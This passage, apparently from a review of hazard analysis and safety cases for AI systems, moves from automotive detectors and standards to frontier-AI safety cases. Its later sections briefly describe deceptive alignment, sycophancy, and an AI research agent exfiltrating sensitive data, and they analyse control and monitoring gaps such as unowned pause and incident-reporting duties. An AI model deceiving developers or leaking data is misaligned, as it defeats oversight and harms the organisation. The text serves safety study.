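1. **From the road to one sign.** The vehicle analysis sets a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. Dividing by the number of signs the car meets over that distance gives the permissible probability of missing any single sign.
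2. **From one sign to frames.** Each sign appears in many frames. The engineers consider how many detections the decision software needs, and how far away it needs them for the car to stop comfortably in bad conditions. This leads to the requirement to detect stop signs in 95% of frames within 80 metres.
3. **Opposite errors.** A false detection could make the car brake and cause a rear-end collision, and a misplaced sign could make it obey an instruction meant for another road. Hawkins adds one requirement to limit false detections and another to place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.
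4. **From frames to a model score.** The detector must reach a mean average precision of at least 0.90, under specified ranges of rain, fog, glare, light, obstruction and damage to the sign. This score combines missed signs, false detections and the position of the boxes.
5. **Data.** The team starts with about 52,000 images of 43 classes of sign from German roads, removes signs that Britain does not use, and adds synthetic images where too few show heavy rain.
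6. **Tests.** People who did not develop the model assemble separate images, including difficult combinations such as fog, low light and partly hidden signs.

The chain lets a reviewer trace any number in it to the hazard that number is meant to control. This is much better than choosing a value such as 0.90 because it seems high.

The derivation of the 95% figure still has several weak steps. Hawkins has the analysts use ISO 26262 to find the acceptable number of misses, but an ASIL would not specify it, so they need another source, such as the accident rate of human drivers. He gives neither that number nor the calculation leading to 95%. Suppose a car meets 50 stop signs per 1,000 miles and is allowed to miss one sign per 100,000 miles. It can then miss one sign in 5,000. To derive the requirement of 95% of frames from that rate, the team would have to know how misses cluster.

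The combined score also loses information. Two detectors could both score 0.90 while one misses more signs and the other reports more signs that are not there. Hawkins requires a justification that the threshold satisfies all three safety requirements, and he chooses among the candidate models by their balance of errors, but a reviewer's job would be simpler if each requirement also kept its own test.

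The limit on false detections seems to allow them in up to 1% of frames. At 20 frames a second, that would be one every five seconds on average, so safety depends on the decision software requiring a detection in more than one frame before it stops the car.

The data requirement is the most ambitious. Hawkins asks for samples of every viable combination of the listed conditions. Rain, fog and glare have four levels each, and light, obstruction and damage have three each, which makes 1,728 combinations. Spread evenly over 43 classes, 52,000 images come to about 1,200 per class. Even if every image of a stop sign showed a different combination, hundreds of combinations would be missing. Some of them will not occur on a road. Synthetic images can fill part of the gap, but the evidence then depends on how realistic those images are.

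The fog test has a similar problem. The chosen model keeps its score of 0.90 up to a haze setting of 0.5, but the aim is to spot signs in fog at least as well as a competent driver. To tell whether the model meets that aim, the team has to know what visibility the haze setting represents and how well drivers spot signs at that visibility.

### Classes of AI technology and levels of use

Outside the car industry, the main reference is ISO/IEC's technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence* (2024). It covers AI in the safety functions of any industry and acknowledges that the mature standards do not deal with AI and that some forbid it. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the text unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

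The report offers an example of a classification with two dimensions. One is the class of technology:

- **Class I:** engineers can develop and review the AI with existing safety standards. A simple linear formula whose parameters an engineer chose by hand could qualify.
- **Class II:** existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify extra methods that reduce the risk sufficiently.
- **Class III:** no known methods do so.

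The other dimension is the level of use. The examples in this table are invented:

| Level | Use of the AI | Example for a car |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, able to make automated decisions | The pedestrian detector that triggers braking |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, without automated decisions | A network that diagnoses a dirty camera lens |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can make automated decisions | A program that generates braking rules |
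| B2 | Used only in development, for a function without automated decisions | A program that helps engineers design a warning display |
| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | A speed adviser that makes emergency braking less often necessary |
| D | Outside the safety function and isolated from it | A voice assistant with no access to the brakes |

The table allows AI to keep learning while in use only at level D, so at levels A1 to C it must finish learning during development. One component can also belong to several classes. The software libraries that run a neural network may be Class I, while the deep-learning model itself is, according to the report, more likely to be Class II or III.

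For the example car's detector, used at level A1, the team's next step depends on whether the detector is Class II or III. If it is Class II, the team can go ahead with an "appropriate set of requirements", which it has to work out for itself, but if it is Class III, no adequate methods are known, according to the report. A detector is in Class II only if adequate methods exist, which the safety case is supposed to establish, so a team that writes "Class II" at the start of its analysis has assumed part of its conclusion.

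The scheme does not rank hazards either. H1 and H2 involve the same detector at the same level of use, so both fall in the same cell. The scheme is better suited to deciding early whether to use AI in a particular place.

A successor under the same title, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (TS 22440), is planned as a technical specification, which can set requirements, whereas a technical report only informs. Its three parts will cover requirements, guidance and examples. A joint group of AI and functional-safety experts is responsible for the work. According to DIN, the German standards body, Part 1 is meant for use alongside existing functional-safety standards. Part 3 was a committee draft in April 2026, and the comment period closed on 11 April. Drafts at that stage can still change considerably, so it is too early for a team to base its argument on the wording.

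### Defence, medical devices and the EU AI Act

MIL-STD-882E, the US defence department's standard for system safety, dates from 2012 and received an amendment in 2023. It usually ranks risks by severity and probability, but treats software differently because its probability of failure is hard to estimate and past data are a poor guide. The standard combines severity with how much control the software has. The resulting Software Criticality Index runs from 1, which calls for the most rigorous work, to 5:

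| Software control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous: acts with no chance for anyone to intervene | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous: leaves time for an independent safeguard or person to intervene | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant: independent safeguards back up its actions | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential: informs a person, but avoiding an accident does not depend on it | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
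| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Hard braking that the driver has no time to override would be category 1. As it could kill someone, its index would be 1.

An index of 1 requires analysis of the code. Nagy and Sivapragasam (2021) consider this impossible for a trained model in *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*. In this research for the US Navy's ordnance safety office, they propose giving the AI less control, which moves a potentially catastrophic function to category 3 and its index to 2. They developed the proposals with a fictional system in which two robots deliver hazardous packages to one person. An image-recognition neural network guides each robot over the last stretch, and handing a package to the wrong person counts as catastrophic.

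Reducing the AI's control is sensible advice where the check on it is genuine, but it can reduce one hazard while increasing another. Suppose the example car brakes hard only when a second, independent sensor confirms the pedestrian. Needless braking becomes rarer, which reduces H2. But the car now fails to brake hard if either sensor misses the pedestrian, which increases H1 even though the software's index has improved.

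ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for medical devices, requires the manufacturer to identify hazards, estimate and control the risk of each hazardous situation, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable under criteria the manufacturer sets. Many manufacturers estimate the probability of harm in two parts. If a program recommends ten times the correct dose, they estimate how likely the wrong dose is to reach a patient, then how likely it is to injure the patient. When they cannot estimate a probability, the 2019 edition requires them to list the possible consequences and use those to evaluate and control the risk. The guidance on machine learning, AAMI TIR34971 (2023), keeps this process and adds problems to look for, such as biased data, users who trust the output too much and models that change after release.

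Article 9 of the EU's AI Act legally requires providers of "high-risk" systems to manage risks throughout the system's life. They must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and evaluate them for both intended use and foreseeable misuse. They must also consider what they learn after sale, and take measures until the remaining risk is acceptable. Providers must test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" they have set beforehand, but Article 9 gives no scale for ranking risks.

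*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law postponed these duties when it took effect on 27 July 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as AI that decides who is eligible for welfare benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Article 9 does not apply directly to cars, but EU lawmakers are to take its requirements into account when they write detailed vehicle rules.

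### Whether likelihood belongs in the ranking

Some standard-setters want a numerical failure limit of the kind MIL-STD-882E avoids. *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (2026), a report from China's state media, describes a new international project on AI safety in cars, led jointly by Chinese and American experts. Li Bo, a researcher at China's institute for automotive standards, gives a limit of one failure per 10,000 operating hours for autonomous driving. He wants the standard to divide that limit among AI subsystems in different scenarios.

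A reviewer can compare test results with a fixed limit, but the limit's meaning depends on what counts as a failure, which Li does not define. In a year, a million cars that each drive 300 hours could have 30,000 failures in total and still meet the limit. That might be tolerable if the failures were brief interruptions, but it would be unacceptable if they were crashes. To show with 95% confidence that a system meets the limit, a team needs about 30,000 hours of representative driving without a failure. If the team divided the limit equally among ten subsystems, each would need about 300,000 hours without a failure.

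There is still a good case for estimating likelihood. A detector makes errors often enough to count, unlike a hidden mistake in the brake controller, which may never show up in testing. The team can measure how often the detector misses people in a given situation and estimate an upper limit on the true rate. Ranking by severity and control alone also wouldn't help the example team set the detector's confidence threshold, where every adjustment makes one hazard more likely and the other less likely. Both hazards could kill someone, and if the driver has no time to intervene in either, both get an index of 1.

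The objection is that a measured rate holds only for the version of the detector tested and for conditions like those in the test. Suppose each of a million drivers encounters a pedestrian stepping into the road three times a year. The driver overlooks one pedestrian in 100, and daytime tests suggest that the detector misses one in 10,000. Multiplying these figures gives three collisions a year. Now suppose 1% of the encounters involve dark clothes at dusk, where the driver and the detector each miss one pedestrian in ten. Those encounters alone cause 300 collisions a year. The first calculation was correct for daylight but underestimated the overall risk by a factor of about 100.

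Much of the disagreement goes away if the team separates ranking hazards from accepting the finished car. It has to rank hazards early, often before there is a detector to test, so any failure rate would be a guess. It can already assess severity and degree of control, and it can assess exposure by counting how often pedestrians step out, which doesn't depend on how the detector works. To accept the finished car, the team needs measured failure rates for each important situation, with the uncertainty stated.

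Where there are too few tests to estimate how often the detector misses someone, as there may be for wheelchair users at dusk, the safest course is to assume that it will miss them and ask what else would prevent the collision. ISO 14971 applies the same logic to harms whose probability nobody can estimate. This approach can be expensive, because it may require another sensor or a narrower operating context, but making up a probability would only hide that expense.

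## From the hazard record to the safety argument

After ranking its hazards, a team has to show a reviewer what it did about each one. Traceability means linking each hazard to its requirements, measures and evidence, and linking each piece of evidence back to a hazard. The team can then find hazards that need more work because they have no evidence. It may also find a test report with no linked hazard, in which case either the report is unnecessary or the hazard log is missing an entry.

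Learned components make traceability harder. An engineer can trace a requirement for the example car's brake controller to particular lines of code. For a neural network, the trace may end at the whole network or a broad set of training data, as Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) observe in argument templates that Adelard wrote for Britain's defence research laboratory. Engineers can show that the network handles particular test cases, but not that it meets the requirement in general. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest testing each requirement with more cases and stating more clearly what the network can and cannot detect.

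### A hazard-log entry for H1

The example team needs several entries for H1, because the car can fail to slow for different people and for different reasons. This entry, with invented figures, covers people in dark clothes at dusk:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | H1: The car is on course to hit a pedestrian and does not slow in time |
| Person harmed | A pedestrian on foot, in dark clothes (L1: death or injury) |
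| Function | F1: The car slows in time when the driver does not react |
| Type of behaviour | Omission: the controller does not command braking (U1) |
| Context | A city street at dusk, dry or wet; the car travels at up to 50 km/h; the person steps out at least 18.5 metres ahead |
| Component error | The detector misses the person in ten or more consecutive frames |
| Requirement | The detector marks the person before missing ten consecutive frames, in all but 1 in 10,000 such encounters |
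| Measure | Developers retrain the detector with more images of people in dark clothes at dusk |
| Evidence | Braking trials on a dry track, in which the car stopped from 50 km/h in 12.1 metres; 30,000 simulated encounters at dusk without a run of ten misses |
| Remaining doubt | The detector may do worse on real images than on simulated ones |

The team can turn the entry into a short argument, which belongs beneath the goal that the car slows in time for a pedestrian in its path:

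- Goal A: In the context given in the entry, the car stops before reaching the person in all but 1 in 10,000 encounters.
- Goal B: The car stops in time whenever the detector marks the person before missing ten consecutive frames. (Solution: report of the braking trials)
- Goal C: The detector does so in all but 1 in 10,000 encounters. (Solution: report of the simulated encounters)

Goals B and C together support Goal A. The argument is wrong, even though every field is full and every link is in place, because the context includes wet roads and the team tested the brakes only on a dry track. If the car can slow at only 5 m/s² in the wet, instead of 8 m/s², it needs about 19.3 metres to stop. It then hits a person who steps out 18.5 metres ahead, even if the detector marks her in the first frame.

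Goal B is therefore false, and Goal A is no longer supported. Goal C still holds, so training the detector further would not help. The team could limit Goal A to dry roads, or claim protection on wet roads only for people who step out at least 26 metres ahead.

Hawkins and colleagues state in SACE, their guidance on autonomous systems, that the safety requirements at each level of the design must both trace back to those above and preserve their intent. The ten-frame limit traces back to H1, but on a wet road it does not preserve the intent of stopping in time.

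A missing entry affects a different part of the argument. Suppose the log has no entry for wheelchair users. Goals A, B and C could all be true, because they concern only people on foot. But they would not establish the broader claim above them, that the car slows in time for a pedestrian in its path, because the team left out a case when it divided that claim.

### Arguing that the list is good enough

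An assurance claim point marks an element of a safety argument that needs a separate argument to justify confidence in it. In Goal Structuring Notation, it is a small black square. The separate argument keeps claims about the team's work apart from claims about the car, so a reviewer can follow the argument about braking without reading about the analysts' qualifications, and can check those in the separate argument.

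Hawkins and colleagues place one of these points on the definition of the operating context and another on the list of hazardous scenarios. Most of the patterns in SACE exist to supply the arguments that such points call for. The pattern for hazardous scenarios starts with the claim that the team has identified all of them, and supports it in two ways:

- The team followed an adequate process. It correctly analysed the decisions in every operating scenario, and it adequately considered how the system interacts with its environment. The evidence for both claims is the decision analysis report, which for the example car would contain the kerb analysis.
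- Validation gives confidence in the resulting list. The evidence is a separate validation report.

The validation requires checking that the list includes all hazardous scenarios, that the analysis covered every relevant agent, environmental feature and decision, and that each scenario is clear enough for engineers to derive safety requirements from it. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that a suitably qualified and experienced person, independent of the team, review both the list and the reasoning behind it. The team can also run further analyses, such as simulations, that might expose mistakes in the original analysis.

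The validation report seems the more valuable evidence, because the decision analysis report is a product of the process being assessed. But both reports can omit the same thing. If the model of the operating environment omits wheelchair users, the kerb analysis will probably omit them too, and a reviewer who checks the analysis only against that model will find nothing missing. SACE requires a separate confidence argument for the model, so a reviewer has to read that argument too to judge the hazard list.

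### Three reusable structures

A team can adapt a published structure instead of writing every argument from scratch. Three such structures cover different parts of the argument from a hazard to a safety claim.

Gleirscher and Carlan concentrate on the links between the results of an analysis and the measures that follow. Their pattern has three modules:

- Module M divides the argument between single failures, which FMEA finds, and dangerous events in the whole system, which fault trees and STPA find.
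- Module CR ("causal reasoning") follows the logic of the chosen method. An argument from a fault tree, for example, claims that designers have eliminated the likely combinations of causes or made them acceptably rare.
- Module HC ("hazard countermeasures") takes one cause at a time. It claims that engineers derived a requirement from the cause, changed the design to meet it and verified the change.

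In their train-door example, the train may depart with its doors open if an optical sensor and the additional infrared sensors all fail. The argument links that combination of failures to a design with more robust sensors, and then to the verification of the new design, so a reader can trace the response back to its cause.

The hazard template by Bloomfield and colleagues addresses the quality of the analysis as a whole. Three of its claims are that the criteria for judging risk are adequate, the process is appropriate and the analysts are suitably qualified. Another three concern the results, and state that the analysis identifies all relevant scenarios, all credible causes and all potential controls. The template includes suggested evidence for each claim, such as minutes of review meetings, simulation results and incident reports. A team could use it for the argument at the assurance claim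 point on the hazard list. Unlike SACE's pattern, it has separate claims about the analysts' competence and the identification of controls.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers of modern AI systems cannot list every hazard before operation, because some capabilities and risks emerge only during testing or use. The team, based at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, reviewed 112 studies and found that safety cases often left the criteria for acceptable risk vague and were inconsistent about traceability and the quality of evidence. At most 10% of the studies linked claims to monitoring after deployment.

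Their templates classify claims, arguments and evidence, and require a team to state any threshold or comparison system it relies on, the quality criteria for its evidence, and the changes that will trigger a new check. Four patterns show how to combine these parts for hazards discovered during evaluation, comparison with an existing system when no correct answer is available, systems that keep changing, and decisions based on numerical thresholds.

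All three structures leave important judgements to the team. Gleirscher and Carlan assume a proper hazard analysis and do not address whether its evidence is adequate. For simplicity, they also omit failures with a common cause, although dirt might block both kinds of sensor on the train door. Bloomfield and colleagues leave the team to decide which scenarios are "relevant" and which causes are "credible". With the templates by Lee and colleagues, the result depends heavily on the comparison system, because a weak one can make a new system look acceptable.

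None of the structures has had a demanding trial. Gleirscher and Carlan taught an early version of theirs to 18 master's students, who worked in six groups of three. Four groups could use it directly to build an argument from their earlier analyses. This suggests that trained beginners can apply the pattern, but not that it leads to sounder arguments. Bloomfield and colleagues discussed their work with defence staff and outside experts at two workshops in 2020, one on requirements and the other on sensors and safety monitors, so neither focused on the hazard template. They left applying the templates to a specific vehicle for future work.

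Lee and colleagues tried their comparison pattern on a government system in which the language model GPT-4o replaces one of the two people who score each tender. No tender has a definitively correct score, so they compared the new process with the old one on 200 synthetic tenders. Inconsistency between reviewers averaged 3.0% with two people and 2.8% with one person and the model. Lee and colleagues conclude that the new process is no worse than the old one.

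That conclusion is stronger than the figures justify. If the percentages refer to the share of tenders, the gap is less than half a tender in 200. The pattern also requires a limit on the difference between the two processes, but Lee and colleagues apply their 5% limit to the new process's full 2.8%. Consistency is also weak evidence that the process is "at least as safe, fair, and reliable", because two reviewers can agree and still treat a supplier unfairly.

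### Form-filling and confirmation bias

Templates can encourage people to fill in forms instead of thinking. With the H1 entry, for example, a busy team could see ten full fields and move on without noticing the wet road.

Templates may also steer a team towards evidence in the system's favour. Confirmation bias is the tendency to prefer information that supports what one already believes. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a proposal by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby for more rigorous assurance cases, calls it a natural concern because people build the case to support the system. The example team wanted to show that the car stops in time and chose a dry track.

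Gleirscher and Carlan reply that FMEA, fault trees and STPA are all meant to show that hazards exist. An argument built on their results therefore starts from what could go wrong. This is a good reply for finding hazards, but it does not cover the later steps. Gleirscher and Carlan's countermeasure module has places for a requirement, a design change and a successful verification, so a team that wants to complete it still has a reason to choose a test that the car will pass.

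Bloomfield and colleagues are aware of the form-filling problem. They contrast a template for a legal will, where the user only fills in details, with a word-processor template, which leaves the difficult work to the user. They intend theirs as "scaffolding" for the team's own reasoning. But their hazard template lists ten doubts, and for five of them the suggested remedies include consulting suitably qualified people. Another doubt on the list is that such people are hard to find. A careless team could write "expert review" beside half the list and believe it had dealt with those doubts.

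### Counter-arguments and independent review

A better defence is to record the reasons why the argument might be wrong. Safety engineers call such a reason a defeater, and Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish two kinds:

- A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that a claim is false. The stopping distance of 19.3 metres on a wet road is a rebutting defeater for Goal B.
- An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt a claim without showing that it is false. The possible difference between simulated and real images is an undercutting defeater for Goal C.

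The team recorded only the doubt about images. It might have found the wet-road problem by writing a countercase, which argues for the opposite of the top claim. Someone arguing that the car will hit pedestrians at dusk has good reason to ask about rain.

*Assurance 2.0* recommends documenting the search for defeaters as systematically as engineers document hazards. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) treats a case as incomplete until the team has either refuted each defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. Under this rule, after logging its doubt about simulated images, the example team would have to either test the detector on enough real encounters or openly accept the uncertainty. Because safety teams have limited time, the paper also proposes a way to decide which defeaters to address first.

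The search for defeaters can become superficial too. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) warns that, without a systematic process, confirmation bias and differences in reviewers' expertise can weaken the search. Some organisations search only once, while others return repeatedly to the riskiest areas. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard record for each defeater and demonstrates it in two case studies from different fields. Such records should make doubts easier to review and update, but a team can still fill them in without much thought.

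Independent reviewers have less reason to defend the team's work. *Assurance 2.0* regards competent, diligent outsiders as a good defence against confirmation bias, but notes that they usually become involved only periodically and towards the end. If a reviewer of the H1 entry asks about wet roads when the team first sets the ten-frame limit, the correction may take one calculation, but after the tests the team may have to repeat 30,000 simulated encounters with a stricter limit.

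Review cannot remove all doubt. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that people who lack confidence in the reviewers may also lack confidence in the list of doubts the reviewers produce. They warn against responding with disproportionate layers of argument. For H1, adding a brake engineer to the review would probably be more useful than commissioning a separate assessment of the reviewers.

### When the model, its data or its use changes

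A correct argument can become wrong after the team has finished it. These invented changes affect different parts of the argument for H1, assuming that the team has now limited it to dry roads:

| What changes | Example | Effect on the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Developers retrain the detector | Goal C needs new tests, but Goal B still stands |
| Data | Developers discover that some test encounters also appeared in the training data | Goal C loses some of its evidence, although the car is the same as before |
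| Use | The manufacturer allows automatic braking at up to 60 km/h | Goal B becomes false, and the tests for Goal C no longer measure the right thing |

At 60 km/h the car needs about 17.4 metres to stop and travels about 0.8 metres between frames. If a person steps out 18.5 metres ahead, two consecutive misses, instead of ten, are now enough to cause a collision. The report of 30,000 encounters without a run of ten misses is still accurate, but it does not show how often the detector misses two frames in a row. With a traceable log, the team can start from the speed in the context field and find every requirement and test that depends on it.

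Lee and colleagues describe a safety case pattern for systems that keep changing. Its top claim is that the system remains acceptably safe after a particular update. The development team supports this claim by showing that it controlled the update, that the new version does not perform significantly worse than the old one, and that safety indicators stay within limits it set beforehand. Setting the limits beforehand prevents the team from choosing ones that the new version happens to meet.

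The comparison still needs separate results for each group of people at risk because, as in the earlier test with wheelchair users, an update can raise the overall detection rate and still put some people in more danger.

Lee and colleagues also note that an organisation may not control the changes. If it builds a product on another company's model, the supplier can alter the model without notice, and the evidence may stop being valid without the organisation knowing.

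When changes come too often for a full reassessment, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest defining in advance which changes are acceptable and monitoring performance continuously. They also recommend limited deployment after a change, to gain confidence before wider use. But they point out that refusing an update can be more dangerous than accepting it, for example when the update corrects a critical flaw. If the example team holds back a retrained detector until it has completed another 30,000 encounters, the old detector stays on the road and may continue to miss people at dusk. The team therefore has to assess the risk of waiting as well as the risk of the update.

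## General-purpose models without a fixed function

The analysis of the example car started from F1, which states what the automatic braking is for, and from an operating context of city streets at up to 50 km/h. A large language model has no fixed function or operating context. People use the same model to summarise a lease, write software or ask how much of a drug to take, and other companies build it into products whose users find more uses. The developer therefore cannot list all the uses, although it can list those it has tested.

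Guide words are little help when a system has no fixed function. For a car, "omission" can mean failing to brake, but a model that leaves out a drug's side effects has omitted something only if the person asking needed to know them. The same answer could be safe for a pharmacist and dangerous for the parent of a sick child. A safety case also covers a specific use in a specific environment, so it is hard even to state the claim that a model is safe in general.

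The problem is greatest for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Analysts can respond in at least three ways:

| Approach | Starting point | Who can do it | Likely gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyse each deployment | The function and context of one product | The company that builds or runs the product | Dangers that arise before deployment or add up across products |
| Start from severe outcomes | A short list of catastrophes | The model's developer | Lesser harms, and catastrophes nobody listed |
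| Analyse the organisation | The people, rules and tools that control the model | The developer, or an outsider with access to its records | Harm to people outside the organisation |

### One deployment at a time

A company that builds a product on a model can give the model a function. If a hospital uses the model to draft discharge letters, a team can ask what happens when a letter is late, leaves out a drug or gives the wrong dose. The usual hazard analysis methods then apply with little change.

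*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* offers prompts for finding AI-related causes in a particular system, and demonstrates them on an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. It focuses on a simple setup already in use. It does not fully cover systems with several AI agents or systems that modify their own training, and does not address whether anyone should train a more capable model.

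Separate analyses can also hide the total risk. Suppose 10,000 companies use the same model, and each accepts a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that its product will cause a death. Each decision may look reasonable, but together the products would cause about one death a year. The risks are also linked, because a flawed update to the model could make all 10,000 products more dangerous at once. The developer is in the best position to notice this combined risk, but it may never see the companies' analyses.

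### Why developers start from catastrophes

Many alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems act as people intend, begin instead with a few outcomes that would be unacceptable in any setting. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, propose six steps modelled on FMEA:

1. Define the "macrosystem", which includes the AI models, other software and people, and the setting in which it will operate.
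2. Specify the unacceptable outcomes.
3. Justify assumptions about the setting, such as that companies with permission to retrain the model will follow the terms of service.
4. Divide the macrosystem into subsystems, such as an AI agent and the program that monitors its output.
5. Assess whether any subsystem could cause an unacceptable outcome by itself.
6. Assess whether subsystems could cause one by interacting.

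The team names the outcomes before it examines any part, unlike in an ordinary FMEA. One reason is that a reviewer can investigate the claim that "the model's parameters will not leave the server", whereas "the system won't cause a catastrophe" is too abstract to check.

Starting from outcomes can also make unknown uses matter less. If a model could not help anyone build a weapon of mass destruction in any realistic setting, its developer does not need to know every setting. Clymer and colleagues call this an inability argument. To support it, a red team, thinking like an attacker, looks for ways to cause the outcome and designs test tasks that the model would have to complete in the process. The developer then shows that the model fails those tasks even after extra training meant to help it succeed.

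Another reason is that ranking harms by severity lets a developer with limited time address the worst dangers first. Clymer and colleagues suggest defining a catastrophe by a level of harm, such as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths, and setting lower acceptable probabilities for worse outcomes. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* likewise ties its safeguards to "High" and "Critical" levels of dangerous capability rather than to a list of uses.

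The inability argument does not fully remove the problem of unknown uses. The red team has to be about as good as the model's users at finding dangerous strategies, and Clymer and colleagues concede that a red team is unlikely to consider them all. The argument also stops holding once a model is capable enough to cause the harm in question. The developer then has to argue that its safeguards work or that the model behaves well, and both arguments depend on where and how people use the model.

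### The dispute over what counts as a hazard

Feakins and colleagues object that safety cases for frontier AI define hazards inconsistently. Some count only harm above a catastrophic threshold, while others include a model's ability to help someone make a weapon. To test these definitions, Feakins and colleagues ask whether goal misspecification, where developers train a system towards a goal that differs from what they want, is a hazard whenever it happens or only once it could cause billions of dollars in damage. They also ask who decides.

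The narrow definition of a hazard makes the confusion easier to see. Thousands of deaths are a loss, the ability to help make a weapon is a property of the model, and a misspecified goal is a cause. A hazard would be closer to "a member of the public can get workable weapon instructions from the model", which leads to deaths only if that person wants to use them. A catastrophic threshold also excludes lesser harms, such as the psychological harm a model might cause by telling users what they want to hear (sycophancy).

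Feakins and colleagues also criticise the timing of these safety cases. Clymer and colleagues focus on the decision to deploy, although they say developers could adapt their framework to decisions about training. Feakins and colleagues reply that aircraft engines are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, not merely because the aircraft did not crash in tests. A frontier safety case should therefore explain the developer's earlier decisions as well as report the final tests.

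The top goal of their own case study, drawn in Goal Structuring Notation, is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. The two "hazardous events" below it are deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims but has others, and the capability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each event, the argument covers controls during development, during deployment and afterwards.

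A separate example shows how a team could reduce the weapons risk step by step:

- The training data contain relevant information, and there are too many data to remove all of it.
- The developers therefore use people's feedback to train the model to refuse dangerous requests.
- Because that training is imperfect, they add deliberative alignment, which teaches the model to reason about safety rules before it answers.
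- A named "risk owner" decides whether to accept what remains, including any increase in sycophancy caused by the feedback training.

This shows the developers' decisions, which a set of final test scores would not. But the case study does not resolve the inconsistency. Feakins and colleagues define a hazardous event as one that can cause harm, and neither a capability nor a hidden aim is an event. The top goal also covers only catastrophe, so the diagram excludes harms such as sycophancy unless they could become catastrophic. The evidence comes from published research rather than one real system, so the case study illustrates a structure without testing it.

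Feakins and colleagues also point out that ordinary risk ratings do not work for the most extreme outcomes. If human extinction counts as infinitely severe, even a tiny probability gives an infinite risk, so every developer gets the same rating, however careful. They suggest using the ALARP test ("as low as reasonably practicable") instead, which avoids the infinity but still requires a developer to judge how much each measure would reduce the risk.

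### STPA inside an AI company

The developer's own organisation is one context it does know well. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies STPA there. Frontier developers' safety frameworks mention workshops, expert discussions and forecasting as ways to find hazards, but Mylius reports that they describe no systematic method.

Mylius starts from a published sketch of a safety case in which a language-model agent runs research experiments inside an AI company. The agent has access to valuable code, and nobody knows whether it is trustworthy. He draws the system's boundary around the company and leaves the internet outside. The six losses he considers would all fall on the company: intellectual property, research productivity, reputation, money, legal compliance and the ability to operate. He takes 18 hazards from an assumed threat model, a description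 of the dangers that concern the company, and focuses on one, in which the agent sends sensitive data to outsiders. He then works through the remaining steps of STPA and traces four unsafe control actions to possible causes.

Mylius claims several gains:

- STPA finds human, organisational and operational causes as well as technical ones.
- Each cause links back to a hazard and a loss, so a team can find which parts of a safety case to revise when the system changes.
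- Language models could do some of the work, because the method divides it into small, clearly defined steps.
- Managers and governments could use the control diagrams to prepare for an incident, and investigators could use them afterwards.

The evidence for the first gain is modest. Mylius acknowledges that the original sketch was not meant to be exhaustive, so a longer analysis unsurprisingly found causes it lacked. No team analysed the same scenario using expert workshops or another systematic method, and Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might reach similar results. The hazards also came from the assumed threat model, so the study shows how STPA can explain a known hazard, but not whether STPA would have discovered it.

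To show how much work the analysis takes, Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. If they had done the analysis earlier, fixing the defects they found would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That is encouraging, but the pilot concerned the reliability of Google's services, not the safety of frontier AI. Mylius expects companies to reuse parts of an analysis for other products, and thinks someone who already works in system safety could learn the method in a few weeks. A team can save time by concentrating on one loss, but it still needs a detailed control diagram.

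He agrees that a company that has already identified hazards with very high potential damage should work on preventing those before attempting full coverage. He also proposes a pilot in which one or two people apply STPA to a single threat model, compare their results with those of the company's existing methods, and record the cost. This would supply the comparison that his own study lacks. Meanwhile, he wants developers to state in their safety frameworks which hazard analysis method they use.

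### Gaps in governance and gradual drift

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues use STPA and two related methods, STECA and FRAM, to analyse a generic AI developer whose employees use a coding agent. They reconstructed this developer from company documents, laws and research, so their findings do not describe any particular company.

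STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis) examines a "concept of operations", a document that sets out who will control a system, what they may do and what feedback they will receive. Engineers can use STECA before a detailed design exists. AI developers do not publish such a document, so Carlucci and colleagues assembled one from legislation, safety frameworks and reports on models. They then checked whether each control loop was complete, someone held each safety responsibility and the controllers coordinated. In a second pass, they compared the resulting requirements with other evidence and marked each as evidenced, violated or unknown.

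The public documents describe monitoring and access controls in some detail, but say less about who is responsible for them. Four control actions have no named owner:

- maintaining the policy on access
- assessing catastrophic risk and producing quarterly summaries
- pausing, restricting or rerouting the AI's work
- reporting incidents

Carlucci and colleagues consider the lack of an owner for risk assessments and summaries especially important, because these correspond to legal duties and outsiders should be able to verify them. They also found that the documents name controls such as sandboxing, which restricts what a program can reach, but not who writes the policies that the controls enforce. One named controller may temporarily expand a deployment before an audit, but no one has stated authority to reduce it.

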